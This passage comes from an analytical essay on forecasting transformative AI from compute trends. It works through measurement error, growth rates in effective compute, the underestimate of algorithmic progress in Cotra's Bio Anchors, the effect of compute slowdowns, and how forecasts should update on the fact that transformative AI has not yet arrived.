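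METR meant this as reassurance, and two years is fairly little for so large an error. But all of that error carries into the forecast, where no larger uncertainty hides it. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a task length of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, which is about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. Better measurement would make task-length forecasts considerably more precise, and also forecasts of when a developer will first train a model with, say, 10^30 effective FLOP. Tracking looks useless for dating transformative AI because nobody knows how much compute it needs, and the quality of the measurements has little to do with it.

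### The same result in probabilities

People who plan for transformative AI usually want to know how likely it is to arrive by a certain date. In the invented example, compute crosses three of the ten orders of magnitude in the next three years, so the chance that transformative AI arrives by then is 30%.

Suppose today's level is twice as high as the forecaster thought. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the requirement must lie between 10^28.3 and 10^38. Three years of growth cover 3 of those 9.7 orders of magnitude, so the chance of reaching the requirement in that time is 31%. If today's level is half as high as the forecaster thought, three years cover 3 of 10.3 orders of magnitude, and the chance is 29%. Even a level ten times higher or lower would change the chance only to 33% or 27%.

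These numbers assume that the range starts at today's level of compute. The forecaster might instead have a separate reason to rule out any requirement below 10^28. Overestimating today's level would then cause a larger error, because compute first has to grow to the bottom of the range. If the true level is half her figure, this takes nearly four months, and the chance of arrival within three years falls to 27%. If it is a tenth of her figure, this takes a year, the three-year chance falls to 20%, and the one-year chance falls from 10% to zero. The spread in arrival time hardly reflects these changes, so the case against tracking is weaker for forecasts of the next year or two than the table suggests.

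The probabilities are much more sensitive to errors in the compute figure when the range is narrow. If the requirement lies between 10^28 and 10^30, the chance of arrival within a year is 50%. If the range is again adjusted to start at the true level of compute, a twofold error changes this chance to 43% when compute is lower than estimated, or 59% when it is higher. A tenfold error changes it to 33% or, if compute is already at 10^29, to 100%.

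### When the errors are related

Bell warns that adding squares is correct only if the errors are independent. Bell recommends asking whether a large error in one input could cause a large error in another, and in compute forecasts it sometimes could.

Suppose a forecaster studies the best current model and concludes that transformative AI would take a million times as much compute. If her figure for the current model's compute is ten times too high, her estimate of the requirement is also ten times too high. The ratio between them is still a million, so her forecast date doesn't change. She therefore doesn't need any figure for today's compute.

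Errors can also reinforce each other. Converting Cotra's requirements from 2020 algorithms to 2023 ones means subtracting three years of algorithmic progress, and estimating today's effective compute means adding the progress since 2023. A forecaster who overestimates how fast algorithms improve will therefore set the requirement too low and the current level too high, and both errors make the forecast date too early. At worst, the two spreads add. For a ten-order range and a factor-of-two error, the total is 2.89 + 0.30 = 3.19 years, about 10% more than with an exact figure. The conclusion for wide ranges therefore still holds, though by a smaller margin.

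The arithmetic also assumes that the forecaster already has a fairly recent figure. Someone who still used GPT-3's training compute as the current level would be too low by more than three orders of magnitude compared with Grok 4, even before counting better algorithms. At the example's growth rate, that error makes the gap look more than three years longer than it is, which matters under any plausible range for the requirement. The argument against tracking is therefore an argument against refining a figure that is already roughly right, and forecasters have such a figure because people have been tracking compute.

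By comparison, a factor-of-two error changes the gap by 0.3 years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### What the figure is worth to someone with a decision to make

A small change in a forecast can still be valuable if a lot depends on it. Economists call this the value of information: how much better someone's decisions turn out, on average, because they learned something before deciding. Kuwayama (2021), in *Value of Science 105*, gives the example of satellite data on toxic algae in a lake. Managers used the data to close the lake seven days earlier than they otherwise would have, and the benefit was that about 400 fewer people fell ill. If they would have closed it on the same day anyway, then no matter how accurate the data were, they would have had no value for that decision. Kuwayama likewise points out that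 a system that predicts asteroid impacts perfectly does little good if nobody can do anything about the asteroid.

The invented example can be extended to compute. A government department can spend $30 million on preparations that will prevent $100 million of damage if transformative AI arrives within three years, and will be useless if it doesn't. If the chance of arrival is 30%, the preparations prevent $30 million of damage on average, which is exactly what they cost. The department could reasonably go either way, so new information is most likely to help at this probability.

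Suppose the department's figure for today's compute is equally likely to be half or twice the true level, and an analyst offers to find out which. If the chance of arrival turns out to be 31%, the department goes ahead and gains $1 million on average. If it turns out to be 29%, the department does nothing and breaks even. Since the two results are equally likely, the analyst's answer is worth about half a million dollars.

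If the preparations had cost only $20 million, the department would have gone ahead at either 29% or 31%, so the answer would have been worth nothing. In the original case, learning the requirement itself would be worth $21 million, more than 40 times the value of the exact level. The department would spend the money only in the 30% of cases where transformative AI was coming in time, and would gain $70 million in each.

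Half a million dollars is about 0.5% of the damage at stake. If the damage were $100 billion and the preparations cost $30 billion, the same calculation would make the exact figure worth about $500 million, enough to buy many satellite photographs. An exact figure can therefore be worth buying even though the critic is right that it hardly narrows the forecast. Its value depends on the stakes and how close the decision is, and has to be weighed against its price. Most decisions won't be close enough for two percentage points to change them, and few governments have a rule precise enough for such a small difference to matter.

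Some decisions depend directly on how much compute a training run uses. If a law required extra safety tests for every run above 10^28 FLOP, regulators would need to know which runs exceeded that threshold, however much compute transformative AI turned out to need. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose observable triggers in advance for revising their plans, but their examples are AI capabilities, such as completing software projects that take several weeks, which don't depend on an exact compute figure.

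People also tend to measure the wrong things. Overcoming Bias' *Missing Measurements* quotes the decision analyst Douglas Hubbard, who calculated the value of information for every variable in about 20 large IT investments. Each investment had 40 to 80 variables, and for the vast majority the value was zero. Clients had usually spent the most time on variables with little or no information value, and had routinely never measured the ones that mattered. A 2014 article in *Analytics* magazine calls this the measurement inversion.

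Compute tracking fits the pattern fairly well, since analysts have spent years estimating C, while estimates of R have often been a few people's guesses. But Hubbard's clients could presumably have measured what they had neglected, whereas an analyst who stops counting chips can't simply measure R instead.

This case against tracking assumes that the growth rate is known and the range for the requirement is fixed, and counts only the benefit of a better figure for today's compute. But several years of compute records also give an estimate of the growth rate, and an error in that rate adds up every year, while an error in today's level affects the gap only once. The records can also help estimate the requirement, because they show how much compute developers have already used without producing transformative AI and how much it took to train systems with particular abilities. If that evidence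 narrows the range, it reduces s, which accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty in the example.

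## Turning orders of magnitude into years: why the growth rate matters more than the level

A forecaster needs the growth rate to convert a range in orders of magnitude into years. Suppose transformative AI might need up to ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have now. Dividing ten by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the number of years needed to cover the whole range. That is about 18 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year (10 / 0.556), and less than ten if it grows 10.7-fold (10 / 1.029).

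An error in today's level of compute shifts every forecast date by the same amount, while an error in the growth rate shifts distant dates more than near ones. In the invented example, a factor-of-two error in the level moves arrival by 0.3 years, whether the requirement is 10^30 or 10^38. But if compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year instead of one, 10^30 is four years away instead of two, and 10^38 is 20 years away instead of ten. For a mid-range requirement of 10^33, overestimating the growth rate by only 6%, which means assuming tenfold growth a year when it is really 8.7-fold, moves the date as much as a factor-of-two error in the level.

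| Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Chance of arrival within three years | Median arrival | Time to cross the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold a year | 0.5 | 15% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1 | 30% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 32-fold a year | 1.5 | 45% | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |

A factor-of-two error in the level left the three-year chance between 29% and 31%. If the forecaster thinks these three growth rates are equally likely, the spread in arrival time rises from 2.9 years to 4.8, whereas a tenfold error in the level raised it only to 3.1. Knowing the growth rate is also worth more to the government department deciding whether to spend $30 million on preparations. If the department thinks the lowest and highest rates in the table are equally likely, learning which is right is worth $7.5 million on average, 15 times as much as learning the exact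 level.

### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

Cotra's own forecast is the best real example. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander compared its growth rates with later figures from Epoch AI. He considered the forecast together with a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up its own development. The table follows Alexander's breakdown. The 2.8 is the forecasters' total of 3.6 divided by their 1.3 for algorithms.

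| Component | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures | Shortfall (orders of magnitude a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend | Fairly close to Epoch AI's | | |
| Price of computation | Fairly close to Epoch AI's | | |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Included | |
| Physical compute (product of the three above) | About 2.8-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 0.11 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold a year | 3.0-fold a year | 0.36 |
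| Effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year | 0.47 |

The forecasters expected growth of 3.6 in effective compute, which happens to match the growth Epoch AI found in physical compute alone. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the total shortfall.

Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Developers would need 21.6 years to close it at a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, but 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting algorithmic progress alone would have cut the forecast to 13 years, while correcting physical compute alone would have cut it only to about 18. This supports Alexander's view that one bad parameter, algorithmic progress, caused most of the error.

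At Alexander's growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, training compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in 21.6 years. Counting from 2020, that gives a date around 2042, ten years earlier than Cotra's median of 2052. The same increase by 2052 requires average growth of only 2.4-fold a year, so her model must have assumed slower growth later on, and Alexander's rate seems to describe the early years.

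The 2025 update that Alexander relied on, by an author he calls John Crox, compares growth of about 12-fold a year with 2.5-fold. Its high figure differs from Alexander's only because it rounds Epoch AI's physical compute trend to about fourfold a year, where he uses 3.6. Both then multiply by three for algorithms. The low figure is the growth rate in Davidson's interactive model with its original settings, in which training budgets grew about 1.9-fold a year, algorithms improved about 1.2-fold, and hardware improved slowly. Twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years at 2.5-fold a year and 11 years at 12-fold. The correction therefore shortens the time by 19 years in the update's comparison and by ten in Alexander's, mostly because the two use different figures for the growth that earlier forecasts had assumed.

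Alexander also slightly overstates the effect of the growth rates. He reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. In the update, the new growth rates move the date from 2040 to late 2034, and a lower estimate of the compute requirement accounts for the rest of the shift.

### How much the anchors mattered

Alexander notes that the high and low anchors cancel out, and argues that even the choice between short and long horizons hardly matters across a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The second claim is harder to accept. Cotra's central estimates for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, it reaches the first in about 14 years and the second in about 27. That difference is larger than the ten years saved by correcting the growth rate.

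The requirement mattered less in this case because Cotra's average of the anchors happened to be reasonable. Someone who had confidently picked the wrong anchor would have made an error as bad as the one about algorithms. But when growth is faster, a mistake about the requirement shifts the forecast by fewer years. At 10.7-fold a year, the same seven orders of magnitude separate the two dates by less than seven years.

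### Why Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress

Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. She also had a similar result for linear programming software, with a halving time of 13 months, and a second-hand summary of progress in six other fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She lengthened these to between two and three and a half years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and motor control.

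These were sensible reasons for caution, but they lowered an already low figure. Hernandez and Brown's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have given around 18 years for the twelve-order gap if she had used it unchanged. That is closer to 11.7 years than 21.6 is, but it is still well off, because image classification in the 2010s was a poor guide to language models in the 2020s.

Cotra put most of her effort into the compute requirement, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. This is a fairly clear case of the measurement inversion that Hubbard found in IT projects, although in 2020 there was very little research on algorithmic progress for her to use.

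### Growth rates as single numbers

Years earlier, two critics had pointed out the problem with using single guesses for the growth rates. Barnett raised it in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, and Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, called the guesses "static singular values" and thought they made the model overconfident.

Barnett and Hobbhahn disagreed about whether correcting Cotra's errors would make AI arrive earlier or later. Barnett expected it to arrive later. Cotra had assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, but one analysis of the previous decade had found three and a half, and Barnett gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. Hobbhahn also expected slower hardware progress, but he thought algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had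 assumed, and his best guess for the median was 2036. He later withdrew the point about hardware because the slow trend came from measuring chips at a numerical precision that AI training no longer uses. With the lower-precision formats and specialized circuits that developers do use, progress was faster than Moore's law, the long-standing trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

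Ranges would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because a range built around the best guesses of 2022 could easily have left out the threefold growth a year in algorithmic efficiency that Epoch AI later reported. Hobbhahn's best guess was that efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or grew 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, and even his aggressive scenario reached only twofold a year.

Uncertainty about the growth rate makes early arrival more likely, as uncertainty about the requirement does. Suppose the requirement is exactly 10^33 and compute grows by exactly one order of magnitude a year. Arrival is then five years away, and the chance that it comes within four years is zero. If growth is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, that chance rises to one third, because arrival takes 3.3 years at the fastest rate, though ten at the slowest. Cotra examined how her results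 changed under different assumptions, but according to Alexander her analysis still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

### Whether the model only restates Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought the complexity of Bio Anchors obscured a simpler claim. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford however much transformative AI requires, even if that means rerunning evolution. On this view, Bio Anchors mostly assumes that Moore's law will continue and works out the consequences.

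With the hardware progress Cotra predicted, her model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If computers never get any cheaper, the chance falls to 34%, so cheaper hardware accounts for more than half of the probability. One defender of Cotra's report pointed out that the two cases differ by about seven orders of magnitude of compute. Each order of magnitude therefore adds roughly six percentage points, about what one would expect if the requirement were spread over 20 orders of magnitude. Hardware assumptions make much less difference to forecasts of the next ten or twenty years.

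Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. The model is still useful because it calculates when compute will be sufficient. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but unlike the meteor assumption, the speed of hardware progress is a numerical input, and a different value could have moved the forecast date by years. Cotra's hardware figure was fairly accurate. A secondary complaint that Nostalgebraist made almost in passing, that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, turned out to be more important.

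### Getting an accurate trend from rough data

Analysts can estimate growth well even when their individual figures are poor. Suppose they have 20 estimates of the compute used in the largest training runs, evenly spaced over ten years, and each is off by a random factor of about two. They plot the estimates on a log scale and fit a straight line. The typical error in its slope is

error in slope = σ / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

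where σ is the error in each estimate, t is its date, and t̄ is the average date. A factor of two makes σ 0.30 orders of magnitude. The estimates are about half a year apart, and the squared distances from the middle date add up to 184, whose square root is 13.6. Dividing 0.30 by 13.6 gives 0.022 orders of magnitude a year, or about 5% of the yearly growth factor. If compute is really growing fivefold a year, the line will typically show something between 4.75-fold and 5.25-fold. In the invented example, an error of this size changes the time to cross ten orders of magnitude by less than three months.

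If every estimate were instead off by a factor of ten, the error in the slope would still be only about 0.07 orders of magnitude a year. The length of the record matters more, since twenty estimates each off by a factor of two but made over just two years would give an error of 0.11. Even shorter records are worse. For example, Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling* includes an estimate that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Extrapolating that doubling would give 16-fold growth a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

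This calculation only works for random errors. If every estimate is double the true value, the slope is still right and only the level is wrong. But if the early estimates are accurate and later ones gradually drift upward, reaching double the true value after ten years, the slope is too steep by 0.03 orders of magnitude a year. Collecting more estimates with the same flaw doesn't help. If the same drift happens over three years, the slope is too steep by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year.

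Drift is likely when training methods change. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses that this second stage took about as much compute for OpenAI's o3 as the first had taken for GPT-4. An analyst who still counted only the first stage would wrongly conclude that growth in training compute had slowed.

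The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are charted. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A line through OpenAI's numbered flagships would therefore show a slowdown that a line through the largest runs would not. No single line fits well if the growth rate changes, as it did for training compute around 2010.

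### Growth rates in 2026

Spending on compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has therefore grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

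According to Epoch AI, the physical compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In 2025, Redwood Research expected growth to slow to about 3.5-fold a year, the product of 2.6-fold growth in spending and a 1.35-fold improvement in computation per dollar. Past growth was faster partly because training runs got longer. They can't keep getting longer, because a developer who spends a year on one run misses a year of better algorithms. The two growth rates differ by only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

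Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. Ho and colleagues model the relationship between capability and training compute as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. They then found that b had risen by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives their estimate of about sixfold a year.

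Small differences in k change the estimate of algorithmic progress a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The first two Llama generations give k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12, which implies about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. They also assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale of compute, which they didn't have enough data to test.

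Epoch AI's threefold figure measures how much less compute a model needs to predict text equally well. Redwood Research argues that reinforcement learning and better training data can make a model more useful without improving its predictions, so it puts overall progress at about 4.5-fold, though it says this is a judgment by eye. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claims of rapid exponential gains in training efficiency and cites nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the training cost. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the gain is between 2.5-fold and threefold a year, and some of it must come from cheaper hardware.

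The next table combines the estimates.

| Physical compute | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Years to cross ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (Redwood Research) | 3-fold (Epoch AI, text prediction) | 10.5-fold | 9.8 |
| 3.5-fold (Redwood Research) | 4.5-fold (Redwood Research) | 16-fold | 8.4 |
| 5-fold (Epoch AI) | 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central) | 30-fold | 6.8 |
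| 5-fold (Epoch AI) | None (Ho and colleagues, lowest) | 5-fold | 14.3 |
| 5-fold (Epoch AI) | 50-fold (Ho and colleagues, highest) | 250-fold | 4.2 |

Counting chips and data centers more accurately would do little to narrow this range. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI called the "least understood driver" of AI progress in the title of a February 2026 newsletter. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so analysts usually multiply physical compute by an assumed rate of algorithmic progress for each year since the reference year. If they assume threefold progress per year and the true rate is sixfold, their estimate becomes too low by another 0.3 orders of magnitude every year.

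An error in k partly cancels out for forecasters who use the same capability scale for both the growth rate and the requirement. If extra compute helps less than they think, algorithms must have contributed more to past progress, so effective compute has been growing faster. But reaching a given level of capability will also take more effective compute. A forecaster who takes the growth rate from Ho and colleagues and the requirement from Cotra is more exposed to the error.

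### If compute growth slows

All these calculations assume steady growth, which may not last. Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow around 2029, as developers ran short of either money or chip factories. It roughly estimated that AI already used about 15% of advanced chipmaking capacity in 2025, so that share can double fewer than three times before the industry has to build more factories.

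The supply of chips suggests a similar limit. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so for a while their compute can grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. If they start with 25% and their compute grows fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, their share doubles every year and reaches 100% after two years. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as supply, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7. A single training run could still grow faster by taking a larger part of one company's compute. But companies also need that compute to serve customers, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to meet it.

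A slowdown in physical compute might slow algorithmic progress as well, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that

rate of algorithmic improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the current quality of algorithms, E is the compute available for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth of compute then eventually halves algorithmic progress too, and so halves the growth of effective compute.

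They combine this with METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete has grown exponentially, and conclude that task length should grow in proportion to compute. As a partial test, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On log scales, a single slope relating task length to training compute fitted both families fairly well, as their theory predicts. The relationship leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

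They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. If past trends continued, AI agents would succeed half the time at month-long tasks in 2029, but with the slowdown they would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress they require happens before growth slows.

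The same thing happens in the invented example. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for three years and by half an order a year after that. A requirement of 10^30 is still two years away. A requirement of 10^33 moves from five years away to seven, and one of 10^37 from nine to 15. The chance of arrival within three years stays at 30%, but the chance within eight years falls from 80% to 55%.

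The length of the delay depends on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. Suppose physical compute and algorithms each contribute half of the growth, and only physical compute slows. Growth then falls to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, and the requirement of 10^37 is 11 years away, compared with 15 if both slow. Whitfill and colleagues get the larger delay because they assume that experiments are the only bottleneck in research. This assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems take over the research and improve algorithms rapidly without much more compute. When they add researchers' labor to the model, growth slows less if the supply of labor keeps growing quickly.

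AI may already be adding to that supply. According to Epoch AI, people working on OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But a July 2026 Epoch AI report argues that even millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and recombine the results. Whitfill and colleagues' figures are therefore most useful as a forecast if compute remains the main constraint.

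A slowdown in compute growth may also take time to slow AI progress. Redwood Research guesses that the lag is two or three years. Compute records could therefore give forecasters an early warning if they are accurate enough. If growth in the largest runs' physical compute fell from 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.35, compute would be a little more than a factor of two below its old trend after one year. Analysts whose latest estimates are accurate to within a factor of two could start to notice this after a year or so. If their estimates could be off by a factor of ten, they would need nearly three years, and AI progress might already have slowed by then.

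## Learning from the fact that it has not arrived yet

In the invented example, the requirement range starts at today's level of compute, 10^28 effective FLOP, because developers have already trained models with up to that much and none of them was transformative. Suppose the forecaster had begun years earlier with an even spread from 10^24 to 10^38, giving each of the 14 orders of magnitude a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. Once compute has reached 10^28 without producing transformative AI, she sets the lowest four orders to zero, which removes 29% of her probability. The remaining ten orders must add up to 100%, so each rises to 10%.

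Over the next three years, compute will grow from 10^28 to 10^31. The probability that the requirement lies in that range has risen from 3/14 (21%) to 3/10 (30%). Her median requirement has also risen, from 10^31 to 10^33. She therefore expects transformative AI later than she first did, but gives a higher probability to its arrival in the next three years.

A rough figure for today's compute is enough for this update, since a tenfold error changes the 30% by only about three points. The range stays wide because the update removes only its low end. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the spread in arrival time falls from 4.0 years to 2.9. An exact compute figure starts to matter once the range narrows to two orders of magnitude. For that to happen, compute would have to reach 10^36 without producing transformative AI, which would take another eight years at this growth rate.

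### Whether decades of failure make success unlikely

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, worked out how much researchers' failure to build AGI since the 1950s should count as evidence that they will go on failing. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI.

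Davidson's simplest version treats each year as one trial at developing AGI. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300, then after n failures it is 1 in (300 + n), at the learning speed he prefers. This puts the chance of success within 16 years at 5.1% in 1956. After 65 years of failure, the chance for the 16 years to 2036 is 4.2%, less than one percentage point lower. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years, or on evidence his framework leaves out.

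The same rescaling applies to Davidson's framework. Seen from 1956, the chance that success would first come between 2021 and 2036 was 3.5%, and failure up to 2020 raised it to 4.2%. But the chance per trial slowly falls in Davidson's framework, while in the invented example the chance per order of magnitude rises, from one in ten at 10^28 to one in five at 10^33, because the invented range ends at 10^38 and Davidson's has no upper limit. A forecaster whose near-term probability climbs every year should check that she believes 10^38 would be enough.

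Davidson also tried counting each fixed percentage increase in the compute of the largest systems as a trial. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%, because compute was growing quickly and many such increases lay ahead. After combining several versions, he estimated 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

### Why a hard cut is too strong

Setting the low end to zero assumes that a big enough run would have succeeded. But a developer could use 10^28 FLOP to train a weather model and learn very little about whether that much compute can produce transformative AI. Even a serious attempt might use the wrong training method or lack suitable data. Some training also takes too long. Cotra notes that a model learning from year-long episodes would probably have to run at thousands of steps a second to finish training in a reasonable time.

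Suppose the forecaster thinks that if 10^28 FLOP or less were enough, there would still be a one-in-four chance that nobody had succeeded yet. She then keeps a quarter of the probability on each of the lowest four orders of magnitude, so together they count as one full order. Adding the ten higher orders makes a total of 11. The three orders just above 10^28 therefore get 27%, and there is a 9% chance that developers already have enough compute. If they do, transformative AI could arrive without any further growth in compute, and tracking compute would give no warning of it.

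Cotra used a graded cut in 2020 because her lifetime anchor gave substantial probability to requirements that past training runs had already exceeded. She set the probability of requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to roughly zero. Above that, the penalty shrank evenly with each order of magnitude and reached zero at 10^27, so a requirement of 10^25 FLOP kept about half of its probability. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of any other anchor's. She accounted for these losses when choosing the anchors' weights. Elsewhere she describes the update against the lifetime anchor as almost a factor of two, but a 30% loss is a factor of only 1.4.

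Her cut covers training runs much larger than any that had been tried. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, while a run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion at the prices she used. For runs between those sizes, she relied on her argument that if one were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have paid for it, or AI would at least have been contributing far more to the economy.

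This is weaker evidence than a failed attempt, since companies may not know what a larger run would achieve. By 2023 the largest training runs had reached about 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost roughly $100 million in 2020. Several companies could have afforded such a run then, though with worse algorithms. None had done one, even though the market for such models turned out to be very large. Her point about economic value is also weaker now that Anthropic alone spends almost $40 billion a year on compute.

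Extending Cotra's update to the present requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, because her compute requirements assume 2020 algorithms. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If they improved sixfold a year, it would be equivalent to about 8 × 10^29. Both figures are above the lifetime anchor's original median of 10^27, so ruling out every requirement below either one would remove more than half of that anchor's original probability. But the anchor had only 5% of the total weight, and most of Cotra's distribution lies higher.

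### Arrival as a random process

Epoch AI used a smoother method in its 2023 forecast, whose requirements come from the Direct Approach. It treats the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, meaning an event that can happen at any moment, with some average rate. The rate rises with the compute of the largest training run, C, and the requirement, R, is the amount at which one would expect an arrival within about a year:

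arrivals per year = (C / R)^0.3

When C equals R, the rate is one arrival per year, which leaves a 37% chance that a year passes without one. Because the exponent is 0.3, ten times as much compute only doubles the rate.

Epoch AI then fed in a simplified history of AI, with eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. For any requirement, multiplying each rate by the number of years and adding the results gives the expected number of arrivals over the whole period. The chance that none occurred is e to the power of minus that number:

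chance of no arrival = exp(−Σ years × (C / R)^0.3)

If the requirement is 10^25, for example, the three periods contribute 0.03, 0.50 and 1.00 expected arrivals, or 1.53 in total, so the chance of seeing none is 22%. That requirement therefore keeps 22% of its original probability, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. The table gives the same figure for other requirements.

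| Requirement (FLOP) | Expected arrivals so far | Probability kept | Kept after a hard cut at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10^24 | 3.1 | 5% | 0% |
| 10^26 | 0.77 | 46% | 100% |
| 10^27 | 0.39 | 68% | 100% |
| 10^30 | 0.05 | 95% | 100% |
| 10^35 | 0.002 | 99.8% | 100% |

Low requirements become very unlikely but not impossible. The single year at 10^25 FLOP supplies about two thirds of the evidence, and the eight years at 10^17 only 2%. A forecaster therefore needs to know roughly how large the recent runs were and hardly anything about the older ones. If the run of 10^25 FLOP had been twice as large, a requirement of 10^25 would keep 17% of its probability instead of 22%.

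Compared with a hard cut at 10^25, the method removes less probability from requirements below 10^25 but also removes some from those above it. Applied to an even spread from 10^24 to 10^38, it removes about 18% of the probability, while the hard cut removes 7%. The extra loss comes from requirements that no run had reached. If the requirement is 10^27, a run of 10^25 has a hundredth of the compute needed, yet the formula gives it a 22% chance of success each year, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI chose the exponent only to set how smooth the update is. An exponent of 1 would be close to a hard cut, leaving a requirement of 10^27 with 99% of its probability and one of 10^24 with almost none.

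Epoch AI also applies the random process only to the past. For future years, its model assumes transformative AI arrives as soon as effective compute exceeds the requirement, and ignores the chance that a large enough training run fails.

The update makes the median forecast easier to move later than earlier. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied the model's guesses about human readers. Multiplying the length of text that has to pass as human by ten moved the median from 2033 to 2057. Changes in the other direction never moved it earlier than 2025, because the update had already reduced the probability that transformative AI needs little enough compute to arrive sooner.

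The starting point of 2033 came from the version of the model that Convergence Analysis used in May 2024. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, got a median of 2036 from an earlier version. Epoch AI's page gives a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and a 90th percentile of 2084. These results are now mainly of historical interest because their 10th percentile has passed. A forecaster who still trusted the model could rescale its dates in the same way as a range of requirements. Removing the 10% that fell by 2025 lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 from 57% to 47/90, or 52%. The lack of arrival by 2025 is very little evidence against the model, which gave it only a 10% chance.

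### Whether it really has not arrived

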